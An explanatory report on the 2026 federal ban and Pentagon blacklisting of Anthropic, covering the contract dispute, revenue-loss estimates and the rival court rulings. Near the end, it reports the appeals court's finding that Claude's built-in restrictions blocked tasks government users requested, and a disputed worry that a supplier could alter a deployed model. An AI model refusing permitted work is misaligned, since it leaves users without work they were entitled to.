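# What the 2026 federal ban and Pentagon blacklisting cost Anthropic

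## What the government did and what Anthropic had at stake

Anthropic is a US artificial intelligence company that sells Claude, a family of large language models. These systems are trained on huge amounts of text and can write, program and, with the right tools, carry out tasks on their own. Businesses and software developers have driven most of Anthropic's growth, but US intelligence and defense agencies have also used Claude since 2024. That relationship broke down in February 2026 in a dispute over the terms of military use. President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology (the federal ban), and the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) declared Anthropic a supply chain risk (the blacklisting). This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it lets agencies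 exclude the supplier's products from certain contracts. The government had never before publicly applied it to an American company. Anthropic sued, and in December 2026 the blacklisting was still before the courts.

### The July 2025 agreement

The contract at the center of the dispute dates from July 2025. Anthropic announced it as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement" with the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), with a ceiling of $200 million. Other transaction agreements let agencies pay for experimental work outside the ordinary procurement rules. Anthropic was to build working prototypes, tune them on Pentagon data and help officials anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. A press release from the office lists three competitors, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with identical ceilings (CDAO, 2025).

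A contract ceiling is the most the government can pay under an agreement, and actual spending may be far less. The Pentagon set aside $1,999,998 at signing, or 1% of the ceiling, according to the award notice reproduced in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590014* (2025). The database entry dates from August 2025, so it omits any later commitments and doesn't show how much Anthropic had earned by the time of the ban.

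The military also got Claude through other channels. Palantir, a data analysis company with large defense contracts, had built the model into its work on classified networks. *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a March 2026 decision by the federal judge Rita Lin, dates defense use through Palantir to November 2024. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, in March 2025. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, agreed with Anthropic to offer Claude to all three branches of government. By February 2026, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems. The $200 million figure therefore leaves out part of Anthropic's government business, and it probably overstates what the agreement itself had paid.

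### Two usage limits

Customers who buy Claude agree to a usage policy that restricts what they can do with it. The Pentagon's version was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for instance, foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In fall 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses" (officials also used the phrase "all lawful purposes"). According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two usage limits. It would not allow mass domestic surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that select and attack targets with no human in the loop.

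Anthropic's chief executive defended the company's two restrictions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that current models are too unreliable to power fully autonomous weapons, though he allowed that such weapons may one day prove critical to national defense. On surveillance, he argued that the law has fallen behind. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of any person's life. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported the Pentagon's reply that it had no intention of using AI in either way but needed its suppliers to permit every lawful use.

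Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits on Pentagon systems. It could not see the prompts that military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Amodei added that, as far as the company knew, neither limit had yet hindered the armed forces' use of Claude.

### From the ultimatum to the formal letter

Before the government broke with Anthropic, a senior Pentagon official told Axios that the department would make the company "pay a price for forcing our hand like this."

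On Tuesday 24 February 2026, Amodei met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He also said the government might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that Claude was essential to it.

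Trump announced the federal ban on Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline. Agencies were to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for those, like the Pentagon, that relied on it. Shortly after 5 p.m., Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He went further by declaring that, with immediate effect, no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." He made no exception for work unrelated to defense. Lin observed in the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* that, as worded, the post meant a company that ran its customer service chatbot on Claude could not also be a defense contractor. Neither Trump nor Hegseth cited a law.

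Agencies began cutting off access that day. Anthropic said that evening that it would challenge any designation in court, and its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* told customers that Hegseth had no legal authority to impose the wider prohibition.

The formal notice came later, on Wednesday 4 March, when Anthropic received two letters signed by Hegseth and dated the previous day. They designated it a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. 3252 (Section 3252) and 41 U.S.C. 4713 (Section 4713). The use of two laws led to two lawsuits in separate courts, with opposite results so far. The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It concerned the Pentagon's national security systems and did not restrict contractors' other business.

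That same morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had run the negotiations, emailed Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close here," but no deal followed. On 5 March the Pentagon announced the designation, and its chief information officer gave the department 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from its systems.

### The size of the business

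Two weeks before the ban, on 12 February, Anthropic (2026) put its run-rate revenue at $14 billion. Run-rate revenue is recent revenue, usually one month's, scaled up to a year, so the figure implies sales of roughly $1.2 billion a month. The Pentagon agreement looks small beside that:

$200 million ÷ $14 billion = 0.0143, or about 1.4%

Even this is a maximum, because the Pentagon would have to spend the whole ceiling in a single year to reach it. Over the agreement's two years, spending would average at most $100 million a year, or 0.7% of run-rate revenue. The $2 million the Pentagon committed at signing is about 0.014% of that revenue.

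The "$14 billion" in revenue that Axios and Michigan Public both compared the contract with was Anthropic's annual run rate, and the company had not yet earned that much in a year. Anthropic said its run-rate revenue had grown more than tenfold in each of the past three years. A firm that grows smoothly by a factor of ten over a year and ends it at a $14 billion annual pace takes in about $5.5 billion during that year. A full $200 million in one year would be a little under 4% of that rough estimate. This is still a modest share, and it was shrinking every month as the rest of the business grew.

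Anthropic had more at stake with its private customers. The company said that more than 500 of them were each spending on Claude at a rate of over $1 million a year, and that eight of the ten largest US companies by revenue (the "Fortune 10") were customers. It made the second claim in a funding announcement, without saying how much those eight spend or how many of them also sell to the military. Large American companies often do, and Hegseth's post told those that did to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

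### How the measures could cost money

The ban could hurt Anthropic most directly through lost federal sales. It extended far beyond the Pentagon, to agencies that had no part in the dispute over weapons or surveillance. But the lost sales could not exceed what the government was spending on Claude or would have spent later.

Contractors might also drop Claude, either because a designation required it for a particular contract or because they didn't want to risk violating the prohibition. Companies interpreted the measures differently from the start. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that the weapons maker Lockheed Martin would follow the government's direction and look to other suppliers of language models. Microsoft's lawyers concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on projects outside defense.

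No order applied to private customers with no military business, but the measures could still scare them off. A bank or a hospital chain might hesitate to build its systems around a supplier that the president had called a "radical left" company and threatened with criminal consequences. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the measures, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Losses of this kind are the hardest to measure, because customers who raise concerns may not cancel and those who never sign leave no record. They are also potentially the largest, because nearly all of the company's revenue comes from these customers.

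Finally, investors could lower their valuation of Anthropic, which they had just set at $380 billion. The company was planning to go public within the year, and Michigan Public noted on the night of the ban that nobody knew how investors would react to the fight with the administration. A lower valuation would make it more expensive to raise the money that AI development requires, even if Anthropic kept every customer.

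By mid-March there were three accounts of what the government's measures would cost Anthropic. The company told the court that the measures, if they stood in full, could cut its 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. It reassured customers that the designation could lawfully restrict only the use of Claude in Pentagon contract work and that the "vast majority" of them were unaffected, which Amodei (2026) repeated on 5 March in *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The third account was that the dispute helped the brand. The first evidence for this was Anthropic's own report, which O'Brien and Toropin relayed, that more than a million people a day were signing up for Claude in the week after the ban.

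The first two answers both came from Anthropic, and they conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's estimate of billions assumed that the government would succeed in cutting it off completely from federal agencies and defense contractors, while its reassurance to customers was about what the law allowed the government to do.

### Timeline

- **14 July 2025:** The Pentagon announces its agreement with Anthropic.
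- **24 February 2026:** Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses."
- **27 February 2026:** Trump announces the federal ban, and Hegseth's post follows a little over an hour later.
- **4 March 2026:** Anthropic receives the two designation letters.
- **5 March 2026:** The Pentagon confirms the designation publicly and orders Claude's removal within 180 days.
- **9 March 2026:** Anthropic sues in federal courts in California and Washington, D.C.
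- **26 March 2026:** The California court blocks the federal ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation for the time being, though Lin (2026) leaves the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers.
- **8 April 2026:** The federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) refuses to pause the Section 4713 designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).
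- **19 May 2026:** The D.C. Circuit hears argument, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.
- **27 August 2026:** Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims in the California case.
- **25 September 2026:** The D.C. Circuit upholds the Section 4713 designation by two votes to one, while Lin's ruling stays in effect, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).
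- **13 October 2026:** Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).
- **20 November 2026:** With that request undecided, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicts that the full court will probably take the case.
- **November 2026:** Anthropic lists its shares on the stock market.
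- **December 2026:** The blacklisting is still in court.

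## The case that the blacklisting threatened billions in revenue

When Anthropic sued on 9 March 2026, it asked for an emergency court order. To get one, it had to show irreparable harm, meaning damage that money could not repair later, and much of its evidence was about lost sales. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* lists six declarations (written statements under penalty of perjury) filed with the request. One came from Anthropic's lawyer, while a co-founder and the head of policy covered Claude's safety and the failed negotiations. The other three came from executives who could address the company's finances: Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, Paul Smith, the chief commercial officer, and Thiyagu Ramasamy, the head of public sector.

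On this view, Anthropic's losses could far exceed the $200 million Pentagon agreement. If enough agencies, contractors and private customers decided that using Claude wasn't worth the trouble, Anthropic would lose billions of dollars in 2026 alone, and it could not recover that money from the government even if it won its case.

### From $150 million to multiple billions

Ramasamy gave the smallest figure. He expected Anthropic to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue immediately, from existing and expected Pentagon contracts, according to a Reuters summary of the filings in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. Annual recurring revenue is income from continuing contracts, scaled to a full year. If $150 million stopped at the start of March, Anthropic would take in about $125 million less in 2026.

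Ramasamy then extended the estimate to all public sector customers, from whom Anthropic had expected more than $500 million in recurring revenue in 2026. He warned that this revenue could "shrink substantially or disappear altogether" if defense contractors cut ties. Judge Rita Lin quoted a less precise figure from his declaration, "several hundred million dollars," in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). Public sector revenue had grown fourfold between December 2025 and the end of January 2026, and Anthropic projected that it would reach billions within five years. Growth over a month or two is weak evidence for a five-year projection, and much of the revenue Anthropic feared losing would have come from business it had not yet won.

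Smith described what individual customers had done in the ten days since the ban. He didn't name them, but he gave amounts:

- Financial institutions had been negotiating deals worth roughly $180 million combined, and the dispute disrupted those talks.
- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut its contract from $10 million to $5 million. It said the "situation" with the Pentagon made it unwilling to commit to spending more on Claude.
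- A partner that was paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year switched to a rival model for a project at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Anthropic had expected more than $100 million in revenue to follow from that work.

The FDA has no role in weapons or military surveillance, but Trump's order still applied to it, and the partner was protecting its own government business. The financial companies matter more to Anthropic's argument because the reported reasons for their caution were unrelated to a specific government contract.

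Rao estimated in his declaration that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk from Pentagon-related work alone. He also estimated that Anthropic could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other customers that depend on the Pentagon. Across the entire business, "adjusting for how likely any given customer is to take a maximal reading," he thought the measures could cut 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars. He said the effect would be "almost impossible to reverse" if the measures stood, and that a loss of investor confidence would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money.

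| Business at risk | Anthropic's estimate | Executive |
|---|---|---|
| Existing and expected Pentagon contracts | More than $150 million in annual recurring revenue | Ramasamy |
| All Pentagon-related work | Hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 revenue | Rao |
| Defense contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon | 50% to 100% of revenue from these customers | Rao |
| All public sector customers | Much or all of an expected $500 million or more in annual recurring revenue | Ramasamy |
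| The entire business | Multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue | Rao |

These estimates overlap, so they can't be added together. They also show that government sales cannot explain the largest figure. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion, and Anthropic lost all of the $500 million or so that it expected from the public sector, private customers would still have to account for most of the loss:

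$2 billion − $0.5 billion = $1.5 billion

A $2 billion loss would equal about one-seventh of a year's revenue at Anthropic's February pace of $14 billion.

The "maximal reading" Rao referred to was the one in Hegseth's post, under which a military contractor could not do any business with Anthropic. Rao seems to have weighted each customer's revenue by the chance that it would read the measures this way. By that method, a customer worth $10 million with a one-in-five chance of leaving would add $2 million to the forecast, and the total would be an average over many possible outcomes. Lin described the premise differently in the final judgment that the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued in August. In that judgment, "multiple billions" is the loss Anthropic feared if it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors, which is close to a worst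 case.

### Why uncertainty alone could cost sales

Customers had reason to act on Hegseth's post even if they doubted it was lawful. A defense contractor that kept Claude and misjudged the rule could lose its military contracts, whereas one that dropped Claude could usually buy a competing model. A company stood to lose even less by waiting to sign a deal until the rule became clear, but any deal that slipped into the following year would reduce Anthropic's revenue for the current one.

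Customers that still wanted Claude could also protect themselves by asking for the right to leave. Lin found that potential partners had demanded extra contract terms, such as a right to terminate unilaterally. Such a contract may bring in as much money in the end, but Anthropic cannot count on that revenue when it decides how much computing capacity to pay for, which it must do well before customers use it.

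The doubts went beyond whether contractors could keep their Claude subscriptions. In briefs supporting Anthropic, small software developers told the court they weren't sure they could use free, publicly available code libraries that might contain code written by Claude. Trade associations asked whether the Pentagon would reject products already on sale that contained code written by Claude. They also didn't know whether their members could keep hosting Claude for customers "with no defense connection." Major law firms told clients with government contracts to audit their use of Anthropic's technology and prepare to deploy alternatives.

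The question about hosting shows how a dispute with one department could threaten billions in revenue. Google had its own Pentagon agreement, and a corporate disclosure that Anthropic filed with its lawsuit lists Google and Amazon Web Services as affiliates. Taken literally, Hegseth's post required Google to choose between the US military and Anthropic. Nothing in the court record suggests that Google planned to drop Anthropic, but Anthropic had reason to worry about the possibility.

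Some people outside the company expected similar effects. Dan Ives, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, told Fortune (2026) in early March that businesses would now "put pencils down on projects" involving Anthropic, and called its position a nightmare. His comments support the claim that customers would pull back more than they support any particular amount. Unnamed insiders quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) predicted that Anthropic would lose tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years if the blacklisting lasted. That figure is much larger than Rao's forecast, but the two aren't directly comparable because Rao's covered only 2026. The insiders' figure also came without a published calculation.

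### How far the numbers can be trusted

The executives forecast their own company's losses to win an emergency order, which gave them a reason to emphasize the worst outcomes. Their customers were anonymous, so outsiders could not ask the financial technology company whether it would have cut its contract anyway. Companies postpone software purchases for many reasons, and a salesperson who has just lost a deal may be too quick to blame the blacklisting.

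The specific cases also fall well short of the headline figure. If none of Smith's examples overlap, they add up as follows:

$180 million + $15 million + $5 million + $100 million = $300 million

This is 15% of $2 billion, and even the $300 million is a high estimate. The $100 million was revenue Anthropic had anticipated from the FDA work, and some of the other contracts may have run for more than one year. It is also unclear how many of the deals were lost. Reuters reported that the $180 million in talks had been "disrupted," which means they could resume, while Lin wrote that three deals worth over $180 million "fell apart" when they were about to close.

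Rao's largest estimate therefore rests mainly on a judgment about how other customers would behave. Ramasamy himself called the effect on private sales "real but incalculable." That is hard to reconcile with a companywide forecast, although Rao conceded much of this uncertainty by giving such a broad range. Lin summarized it as hundreds of millions to multiple billions of dollars, depending on how customers interpreted the measures, so the top may be ten or more times the bottom.

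The highest losses also became less likely after the hearing on 24 March. The government's lawyer told Lin that Hegseth's ban on commercial activity had "absolutely no legal effect at all" and that the Pentagon did not intend to drop contractors over unrelated work with Anthropic. A company that learned of this had much less reason to adopt the broadest reading of the ban. But the government refused to accept a binding order against enforcing it and said it was still assessing the situation, so companies had no firm promise.

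Some critics doubted Anthropic's figures for a different reason. jorisw, in *Anthropic's Revenue Discrepancy*, summarized an attack by the technology writer Ed Zitron, who pointed out that Rao had sworn to total revenue "exceeding $5 billion" while the company publicly claimed $19 billion. But the $19 billion was run-rate revenue, and the $5 billion was what Anthropic had earned so far. The two are compatible for a company growing this fast. If revenue had always grown tenfold a year and reached a pace of $14 billion in February, total revenue to that point would be:

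$14 billion ÷ ln 10 ≈ $14 billion ÷ 2.30 ≈ $6.1 billion

Anthropic said it had grown somewhat faster than that, which would lower the total. The comparison helps explain the alarm, since a $2 billion loss would equal up to two-fifths of all the revenue the company had ever taken in. It doesn't show that Rao misled the court.

Anthropic answered the charge of speculation by arguing that the losses had already begun. Ten days after the ban, before most companies had time to review their contracts, Smith could already list canceled and reduced business. At least a hundred customers had only raised concerns, but three government contractors had ended their contracts with Anthropic or had received government instructions to do so. Trade associations for government contractors later told Lin of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen," and of members that would have to rebuild products they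 sold to the government. Their account supports the mechanism behind Rao's forecast but can't be used to check his total.

### Lin's finding of irreparable harm

Lin accepted Anthropic's account on 26 March. A brief supporting the company had described the government's measures as "attempted corporate murder," and she replied that they "might not be murder, but the evidence shows that they would cripple Anthropic." She called the evidence of harm to its business and reputation "concrete" and "non-speculative," citing the lost deals, the demands for exit rights and the customers who had switched to competitors. According to her order, many large businesses had signaled within days that being seen to choose Anthropic over a rival was not worth it.

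Courts don't usually treat lost revenue as irreparable, because a defendant who loses can pay compensation. Lin reasoned that this case was different because Anthropic was unlikely to recover its losses from the government. The government suggested that the company could sue for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money against the United States. Lin answered that Anthropic was challenging the policies that excluded it from government work, so a contract claim would not cover the injury.

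Her finding did not depend on Rao's calculations. She held that the probable violations of Anthropic's constitutional rights were irreparable in themselves, as was the damage to its reputation and goodwill. Once she had concluded that some of the financial harm was real and could not be compensated, the exact amount made little legal difference. The order is therefore good evidence that customers were pulling back, but much weaker evidence that Anthropic would eventually lose $2 billion or more. "Cripple" is also a strong word, since the lower end of the forecast was a few hundred million dollars.

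### The D.C. Circuit's narrower view

In an 8 April order on the Section 4713 designation, three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed that Anthropic would "likely suffer some degree of irreparable harm" if the designation stayed in force, and that financial losses are irreparable when a company cannot recover them. They were much less certain about the size of the losses, which they called "not fully clear." They cited Amodei's public assurance that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and evidence that Anthropic had benefited financially from the dispute to some extent.

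The appeals court did not share Lin's view that the threat was crippling, and described "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company." It weighed that risk against courts interfering in how the military obtains AI during an active conflict, and refused to pause the designation. The judges still thought Anthropic had documented potentially significant losses, especially if other agencies followed the Pentagon in removing Claude, and they sped up the case partly for that reason.

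The two courts assessed different threats. Lin considered the federal ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation together. The D.C. Circuit considered only the Section 4713 designation, which the judges understood to allow contractors to use Claude in work for anyone but the Pentagon. The courts also applied different legal tests. The law firm Jones Walker noted that a company asking an appeals court to halt a final agency decision faces a particularly stringent standard.

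By then the broader measures were also on hold. Lin's order took effect on 2 April, after a seven-day delay. Four days later, the government reported that it had withdrawn its guidance against Anthropic and restored access to the company's products, according to an update on Mondaq, a legal news site. This removed much of the basis for Rao's forecast. The measures had been in force together for less than five weeks, too short to show what a full year would have done.

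### No rival estimate from the government

Judging by her two rulings, the government never gave Lin a competing figure. By August she was calling Anthropic's forecast "unrebutted," and she relied on it again when she made her order permanent. The term does not imply that anyone had independently checked the customer probabilities behind the forecast.

The government based its argument on events, telling Lin in the summer that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that its federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The claim about contracts is hard to reconcile with the D.C. Circuit's statement in April that the Pentagon had canceled its agreements with Anthropic. The rise in valuation was harder to dismiss, since Rao had warned that investors might lose confidence.

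Lin replied that both facts reflected the protection her order had given Anthropic since the spring, and she saw no sign that the company would escape the harm if that protection ended. Her answer is reasonable, but it makes the forecast very hard to disprove. Strong results after 2 April could mean either that Rao had overestimated the danger or that the court had removed it in time.

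## The case that the restrictions touch only military work

Anthropic sounded much less alarmed when addressing its customers than it did in court. On the evening of Hegseth's post, it told individual users and companies with ordinary commercial contracts that their access to Claude was "completely unaffected." It said military contractors would, at most, have to avoid using Claude in their work on Pentagon contracts. Amodei held to this position on 5 March, after the formal letter arrived.

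These statements rest on the argument that procurement law lets a government department decide what it buys and what its suppliers put into those purchases, but gives it no similar power over the software suppliers use for their other customers. On this view, the two designations threatened only Anthropic's revenue from Pentagon work, a small part of its business. The argument doesn't cover the federal ban, because Trump's order also applied to agencies with no military role.

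### What the two procurement laws allow

Section 3252 grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left military systems open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems, such as those that handle intelligence, command forces or form an integral part of a weapon. The exclusion can cover software that a contractor buys for one of these systems, but not equipment that the contractor acquires incidentally while doing the work.

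The law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert a system to spy on or disrupt it. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials and find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also explain the decision to committees of Congress. The Pentagon's own rules also require a risk assessment by its under secretary for intelligence.

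Section 4713 dates from 2018 and gives a similar power to the head of any federal agency. It covers information technology generally, so an agency can apply it to an ordinary office system as well as a weapons network. Its definition of supply chain risk covers what "any person" might do, not just "an adversary." An agency must normally notify the supplier and give it 30 days to respond before acting, but it can postpone these steps for an urgent national security reason.

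Disputes under the two laws also go to different courts. Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company excluded under Section 4713 can petition the D.C. Circuit directly within 60 days. Anthropic challenged the Section 3252 designation, the federal ban and Hegseth's post in an ordinary trial court.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
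|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary | The head of any federal agency |
| Systems covered | National security systems | Information technology in general |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Whom an exclusion binds | The Pentagon and contractors supplying those systems | The agency and contractors working for it |
| Status in December 2026 | Lin struck down the designation in August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

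In practice, the Pentagon applied the restrictions to all of its own work. Its removal order of 5 March required officials to remove Anthropic's products from every Pentagon system and network, and to write the prohibition into all current and future contracts with defense companies. That appears to be broader than Section 3252 alone could support, since many office systems don't involve national security as the law defines it. Contractors could still use Claude in their work for other customers.

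### Hegseth's post and the formal letter

Hegseth's post also restricted nonmilitary work. Under its wording, a company that sold boots to the Army could not use Claude to answer emails from civilian customers. The Section 3252 letter would not have restricted that company, because boots are not part of a national security system.

Government lawyers had already told Lin that the post's ban on commercial activity had no legal effect. In the summer they conceded that no statute authorized it, according to the August ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They then argued that because Hegseth lacked the power to order the ban, he could not have meant what he wrote.

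Lin rejected this argument. Hegseth's post had given contractors an unqualified order, effective immediately, and the Pentagon had not withdrawn it in the six months since. She also pointed out that the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the order by "quietly declining to enter into future contracts" with companies that ignored it.

In *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) advised clients of the law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher on 2 March that the post appeared to exceed Section 3252 but "could be enforced informally." They couldn't rule out the Pentagon threatening to designate other companies that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor that lost a bid because it used Claude might never be able to prove it. Anthropic was therefore right about the law, but a contractor could agree and still worry about keeping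 Claude.

### Lin's rulings on retaliation

Lin's injunction of 26 March restored the legal position from before Trump's announcement on 27 February. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency pause, and both sides later agreed to put the appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

On 27 August Lin ruled that the federal ban, Hegseth's post and the Section 3252 designation were retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and violated the First Amendment. She relied heavily on timing. Anthropic's two usage limits had applied for about two years, during which the Pentagon praised Claude and cleared the company for top secret work. The government's records contained no supply chain concern until after the press had reported on the contract dispute. The punishment came a day after Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's politics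 when they announced it.

The only written analysis behind the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the official who was negotiating with Anthropic. He wrote it on 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. He cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk was growing.

The government replied that it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. According to Lawfare's coverage of a July hearing before Lin, the government distrusted both the company and any undisclosed guardrails that might reflect its private moral views. The government argued that such guardrails could endanger troops and civilians if they changed how Claude behaved during an operation.

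Michael's memo claimed that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government stopped relying on this claim after Anthropic submitted undisputed evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The remaining concern was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivery. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it, and that any AI supplier could in theory tamper with a model this way.

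She also found that Anthropic did not fit Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The law concerns covert sabotage, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on two contract terms. The Pentagon had also made procedural mistakes. Its records contained no discussion of any less intrusive measure, and the risk assessment came from Michael, although the rules required one from the under secretary for intelligence. Finally, Lin held that the government had violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving it no chance to respond before acting.

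The government won some points. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, because the company had not shown a clear enough violation. One statutory claim also failed against five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because they had taken only interim steps to comply with the ban. Lin ordered permanent relief but again left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully. The government was likely to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

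In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) criticized the decision on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology." That uncertainty is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, which Lin's ruling allows. It doesn't explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude, or why a contractor should stop using it for civilian customers.

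### The D.C. Circuit's rulings on the Pentagon's own supply chain

The D.C. Circuit refused on 8 April to pause the Section 4713 designation, but it did not decide whether the designation was lawful. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and found almost no precedent. They asked both sides to address whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, and whether the Pentagon had yet taken a procurement action that the court could review.

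The April order supported Anthropic's account that the designation covers only defense contracts. MeriTalk, a site covering government technology, described the designation the same way.

At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, argued that the main issue was trust. She warned of a "very real prospect of new red lines," according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, seemed receptive. They returned several times to the fact that nobody can fully predict how Claude will behave, and Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box," Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Every large language model is unpredictable in this way, including those of the competitors the Pentagon was turning to, so unpredictability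 alone can't explain why Anthropic was a greater risk than they were.

Soon after Lin's August ruling, the government tried to keep it from influencing the Washington case. It told the D.C. Circuit that the two designations were "distinct agency actions" under different laws, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit upheld the Section 4713 designation on 25 September. Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk in the continued use of Claude in its systems "by the Department or its contractors," a passage that Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes. Stanciuc (2026), in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, summarized the majority's main reasons:

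- Restrictions that Anthropic built into Claude had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested.
- Anthropic and the Pentagon had disagreed about whether their contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.
- The Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, and not because the company favored more regulation of AI.
- Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion.

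The majority concluded that it was up to the president and the secretary to balance the technology's risks. On free speech, the headline of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, "Not Its Speech."

Lin had drawn nearly opposite conclusions from similar facts. She discussed one case of blocked tasks at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice or even negligence. She also discussed an incident in which an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Michael did not identify any attempt to stop that use, and Amodei had told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

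The difference between the laws explains part of this conflict. If "any person" can create a supply chain risk under Section 4713, the Pentagon may not need to show that Anthropic was an adversary, as Section 3252 requires. But the courts also disagreed about whether the Pentagon was punishing speech and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond, constitutional questions that depend much less on which law applies. Anthropic (2026) told the D.C. Circuit in its brief that it did not receive the Pentagon's formal determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued. Neither court has to follow the other, so both rulings can stand unless a higher court resolves the conflict.

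The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had sharply criticized Hegseth's decision at the May hearing, dissented. Anthropic requested a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive," as Bot Mutiny reported. The company also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's.

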